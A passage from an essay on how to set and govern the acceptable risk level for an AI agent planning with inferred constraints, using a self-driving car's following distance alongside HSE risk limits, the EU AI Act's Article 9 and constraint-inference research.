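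Many people would object to assigning a point value to an injury. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), acknowledges in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. It adds that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, although society regards some risks as too high to accept.

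The usual reply is that any risk level implies how much reward is worth giving up to prevent a violation. A user who sets δ to 5% for the car acts as if preventing a violation were worth 39 points, as calculated earlier, whether or not the user thinks about it. Only a δ of zero avoids this, and no plan can meet that level under a Normal posterior.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the user was deciding how many points a violation should count for. If the standard deviation were 2 m, the same δ of 5% would imply only 19 points. Someone who insists on 5% in both cases may be valuing violations inconsistently, or may be applying a standard that they think everyone is owed. In the second case the implied number of points is a by-product, but it is still worth calculating, because a very low number can reveal that a standard is weaker than it sounds.

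HSE uses both ideas. It treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefit, unless there are exceptional reasons. Below that limit, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth, a test known as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. For very small risks, HSE would not usually ask for further measures.

The same structure works for δ. Suppose a regulator caps the car's δ at 1%. If the penalty for a violation is 100 points, weighing it against reward would justify a δ of 1.6%, so the cap applies and the car keeps 29.3 m. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the cap makes no difference, because the same trade-off gives a δ of 0.12%.

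HSE has also put figures on the middle region. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued avoiding one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. An operator near the bottom of the region had to spend at least that much per death avoided. Near the intolerable limit, it mentioned a suggested factor of up to ten. For the car, multiplying 100 points by ten would lengthen the gap by 3.6 m.

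### Who has a claim to decide

In research, the developer sets the level by default, often at a round number. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses a CVaR with a tail fraction of 5% unless otherwise stated, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend confidence levels of 70–80% for their simulated robots. Outside research, the developer has a better claim to set the level than these defaults suggest, because it has run the tests and knows where the posterior is weak. HSE's general rule also places responsibility on whoever creates a risk or can prevent it.

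A developer earns more from a machine that performs well, while other people usually suffer the violations. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) point out that most providers would certify their own systems under the draft law. They argue that regulators and the people affected should have a say, because judging a risk acceptable unavoidably involves values.

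The user knows things that the developer does not, such as how bad a delay would be and whether the road is empty or crowded. But users may count only their own share of the harm. Suppose a violation does 100 points of harm, 40 to the people in the car and 60 to the people in the car ahead. A user who considers only the 40 points will choose a gap of 26.7 m and a δ of 4.8%. Counting all 100 points would give a δ of 1.6%, so the user's choice triples the expected harm to the people ahead.

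The people ahead have the opposite incentive. They bear most of the harm and gain nothing from a shorter gap, so they would choose the full 35 m. They have a strong claim to be heard because they never agreed to the risk. But a veto would let them burden the user without limit, and it is often unclear who should speak for them.

Pedestrians may want less caution from self-driving cars than one would expect. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. That study measured general attitudes, so it does not show what risk level pedestrians would choose. They may have been comparing the cars with human drivers.

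A regulator can count everyone's costs and apply the same rule to competing products. It also has some democratic authority. According to HSE's guidance on nuclear power, Sir Frank Layfield concluded in his 1986 report on the Sizewell B reactor that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and he found that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated.

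Public concern can also lead to rules that the statistics alone would not justify. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, although past deaths had been rare and licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE treats this as legitimate, but someone who wanted regulation to save as many lives as possible for the money might disagree.

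A regulator's main weakness is that it cannot know each agent's posterior, and a δ that suits one posterior may be too cautious or too risky for another. It is better placed to set a ceiling on δ and to say whose harm must count. The developer can then derive a level below that ceiling and show how it did so, and the user can adjust the level for local conditions.

### Taking the level from the demonstrator

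The demonstrations may reveal an acceptable level of risk. An experienced driver has weighed speed against safety thousands of times, and what people do may be a better guide than the risk level they give when asked.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, by McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, infers the constraint and the demonstrator's risk tolerance together. In their model, an action may lead to a forbidden state $x$ by accident, but only with a limited probability:

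$$P(x_{t+1}=x\mid x_t,a_t)\le\psi(x).$$

A threshold ψ of zero forbids any action that could lead to state $x$, and a threshold of one removes the constraint. For each candidate state, the method takes the lowest threshold that still permits everything the demonstrators did. If the riskiest action in the demonstrations had a 10% chance of entering $x$, the threshold is 10%. A lower threshold would make that demonstration impossible, while a higher one would permit more alternatives, making the demonstrations less likely. The method also keeps the threshold high enough that every neighbouring state has at least one permitted action.

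The estimate therefore reflects the boldest action on record. One careless demonstrator can raise it for everyone, and further demonstrations can never lower it.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, but the test provides little evidence about whether the method can recover a risk tolerance. They fixed the threshold at 25% for every state, both in the true world and in the candidate constraints. The agent could choose any of eight directions, but 10% of the time it moved in a random one of the other seven. It therefore had a 90% chance of entering the neighbouring cell it aimed for and about a 1.4% chance of slipping into each of the others. Any threshold between those two figures would have permitted the same actions, so the demonstrations could not have distinguished a tolerance of 25% from one of 5%.

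Even a perfect estimate of ψ would not determine δ. The threshold ψ applies to a single step by a demonstrator who knows the constraint, so it covers only randomness in the world. The risk level δ must also cover the agent's uncertainty about the constraint, and it may apply to a whole run. At most, ψ could serve as a ceiling on the total risk from both sources.

Later work takes other approaches. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) learns soft constraints, which already include some tolerance for violations, so a planner that also applied its own δ would allow for violations twice. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer a demonstrator's attitude to risk as a utility function, which describes how much the person values each outcome. Wu and colleagues learn a distribution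 of rewards from demonstrations but choose the risk measure themselves.

### Bold demonstrator or loose constraint

A short following distance can mean that the road is forgiving or that the driver is. Suppose a driver's gap varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the driver picks the target so that the gap falls below the required distance $G$ with probability $p$. The target is then $G$ plus $z_p$ metres, where $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations that a Normal quantity exceeds with probability $p$. If the car observes a target of 26 m, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

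| Driver's tolerance, p | Required gap that explains a 26 m target | Target where the gap varies by 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.7 m | 30.7 m |
| 5% | 24.4 m | 29.3 m |
| 20% | 25.2 m | 27.7 m |

More demonstrations on the same road would measure the 26 m more precisely but would never separate the three rows. Demonstrations in traffic where the gap varies with a standard deviation of 3 m would separate them, because a cautious driver drops back much further there than a bold one (last column). A driver's target in that traffic and the 26 m together determine both $G$ and $p$.

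This is a simple case of a result by Lazzati and Metelli. They show that demonstrations only partly identify a person's utility function, and that using demonstrations from several environments reduces the problem. The remedy works only if both the constraint and the driver's tolerance stay the same across environments. If the required gap is also longer in uneven traffic, the car again has one equation with two unknowns.

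Drivers may also misjudge the risk, or be in a hurry for reasons the car can't detect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models that infer people's preferences from their travel choices, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the inferred reward can also reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. McPherson and colleagues leave human biases about probability to future work.

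Even if an agent inferred the demonstrator's risk tolerance accurately, that would not by itself justify using it. A driver who accepts a 5% risk does so with a particular level of skill, on particular trips, and often with their own life at stake. Their choice does not authorise a company to impose the same risk on strangers across a fleet. The demonstrator's tolerance is useful evidence of what competent people consider reasonable, but someone else still has to decide whether to adopt it.

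### Limits that regulators and the public have set

HSE publishes some of the clearest official limits on risk. It regards an individual worker's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 per year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. It regards a risk of 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both groups. For a single accident that would kill at least 50 people at a major industrial site, the limit is 1 in 5,000 per year.

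HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. The limit for major accidents derives from an assessment of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament.

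In a survey by Liu and colleagues on how safe self-driving cars should be, reported by Insurance Journal (2018), the tolerable level was four to five times as safe as human drivers and the broadly acceptable level was a hundred times as safe. According to ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride*, the tolerable level means cutting the world's yearly traffic deaths from 17.4 per 100,000 people to about three to five. Liu contrasted this with some regulators' view that twice as safe might be enough.

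The survey is closer to HSE's limits than it looks. The existing global risk, about 1 in 5,700 a year, would exceed HSE's limit for the public. A hundredfold improvement would reduce it to about 1 in 570,000, close to HSE's one in a million.

A survey answer is still a poor source for δ, because it is relative to how safely people drive. If people follow too closely on 20% of trips, and deaths fall in proportion to violations, "four to five times as safe" means a violation rate of 4–5%. If people do so on 2% of trips, the same answer means 0.4–0.5%. Respondents may also be reacting to more than the number of deaths. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* summarises work by Shariff and colleagues that attributes the demand for extreme safety partly to greater moral outrage when a machine causes the harm.

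### The EU's rule on acceptable residual risk

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives no number for acceptable risk. The text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks so that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible".

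The choice of δ depends on how far a provider may consider cost. Read literally, a duty to reduce risk as far as is feasible would send the car to 35 m, where it would give up 6.4 more points per trip than at 28.6 m to prevent an expected harm of 1.6 points. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised similar wording in the draft Act, "as far as possible", because it gave providers no principled stopping point and so encouraged them to fudge one. They preferred a standard of reasonableness that weighs costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* likewise proposes interpreting the final Act using Britain's ALARP principle.

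Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a risk level. A provider could use a maximum violation rate as its threshold, but not δ alone, because δ limits only the agent's own estimate.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that would help providers comply. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

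### Why a yearly death risk is not a risk level

It is tempting to take HSE's 1 in 10,000 and enter it as δ. But HSE's figure is a person's chance of dying in a year, and δ is the chance of breaking a constraint, which usually kills nobody. To connect them, a user needs the number of trips per year, $n$, and the chance $q$ that a trip at too short a gap kills a particular person:

$$\text{yearly death risk}=n\,\delta\,q .$$

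Suppose a passenger makes 500 trips a year and $q$ is one in a million. HSE's limit for the public then corresponds to a δ of 20%, and its broadly acceptable level to 0.2%. If $q$ is instead one in 100,000, these figures fall to 2% and 0.02%. Few users will know $q$ to within a factor of ten. The calculation also assigns the whole risk allowance to one constraint, although a passenger can die on a car trip in many other ways.

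A harder problem is that the formula gives an average risk, while HSE's limit applies to each individual. With δ at 20%, four commuters in five face no risk from this source, assuming each uses a different road and the posterior is calibrated. The fifth travels too close to the car in front on all 500 trips and faces a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's limit. Lowering δ makes such commuters rarer but does not reduce the risk each of them faces. Protecting them requires monitoring that would detect the error.

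### One level or one per constraint

Breaking some constraints is much worse than breaking others. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to avoid both pedestrians and tree branches. Its method learns how bad it is to break each constraint. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says how large the differences between the groups are. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, the penalty is 10 points for entering one forbidden area and 100 for entering the other.

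Using a single level for constraints like these is wasteful. Suppose the car has a second distance to keep, with an equally uncertain posterior and the same loss of reward per metre, but a violation loses 1,000 points instead of 100. The best levels are 1.6% for the first limit and 0.12% for the second. Splitting their total equally would give each limit 0.86%. The two gaps together would be 1.7 m shorter, but the expected harm would rise from 2.8 points to 9.5, so the car would be about five points worse off overall.

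The risks of separate constraints add up, so a user needs a risk level for each constraint and a cap on the overall risk. Article 9 similarly requires judging both each hazard and the overall risk.

### Who may change it

A risk level offers little protection if anyone can change it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers one model for dividing responsibility, though it deals with the systemic risks of large models, not with robots. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company following the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give those responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

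For an agent with an inferred constraint, the person responsible for the risk could propose a level, and someone whose pay does not depend on the agent's performance could check the evidence for it. The user might be allowed to make the agent more cautious but not less. However, a stricter limit can also be unsafe. As earlier examples showed, it can leave a car on a motorway without a plan, or send a robot to the one door that is actually off limits. The developer should therefore test the whole range of levels the user can choose.

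The rules must also cover changes that software makes to the risk level. Some of the methods described earlier change the setting after every trip, and replanning can renew the risk allowance without anyone deciding to. In both cases, a fixed range and a log of changes would let a person see what the agent has been permitted to do. HSE reviews its decisions after a suitable interval, partly because knowledge and public expectations change. A new batch of demonstrations is another good reason for a review.

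### What to disclose

People exposed to a risk can't judge its level from "δ = 1%" alone. Besides the technical definition, they need to know who chose the level, whose harm that person counted, and what trade-off between reward and violations the level implies. They also need the measured violation rate, the number of independent cases it is based on, and the share of attempts on which the agent found no plan. HSE aims for similar openness about its assumptions and why it chose one way of estimating a risk over another.

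Small probabilities are easier to understand as counts. A fleet that makes five million trips a year would break the constraint about 250,000 times at a violation rate of 5% and 5,000 times at 0.1%. The Open University similarly suggests expressing a risk as the number of people it might affect per year or per lifetime. It also warns that audiences may not grasp powers of ten. Cutting a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of the original risk, while a further cut to 1 in 100,000 removes only another 9%.

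A reader can also infer from a count that violations are spread evenly over the fleet. If they are concentrated on particular roads, the developer should say so.

### Asking for a number or showing the frontier

A developer can ask a user for a risk level, or show the user the trade-off between caution and violations and let them pick a point on it. No published study appears to have compared the two methods, either with users or with the people exposed to the harm. The surveys on self-driving cars don't provide this comparison, because their respondents judged overall safety and never saw what they would have to give up for extra caution.

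People may choose a different level when asked for a number than when shown a frontier. Someone asked for a number may say 5% or 1% out of habit, without knowing that the car will keep a distance of 26.6 m at 5% and 29.3 m at 1%. A frontier shows this trade-off, but the range of levels on the plot and the scale of its axes may influence the choice.

An experiment could test this with two tasks that differ only in the car's uncertainty, which is 4 m in the first and 2 m in the second. If a participant answers 5% both times, the implied penalty for a violation is 39 points in the first task and 19 in the second. Keeping the penalty at 39 points would mean choosing 5% and then 2.2%. The researchers should also ask participants for their reasons, since someone who regards 5% as a standard owed to everyone would be right to repeat it.

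Another risk of showing the frontier is that the user may pick whichever point makes the test results look good. To prevent this, the developer can show a frontier from simulation, record the user's choice, and only then run the validation test. The threshold would be defined before the test, as Article 9 requires.
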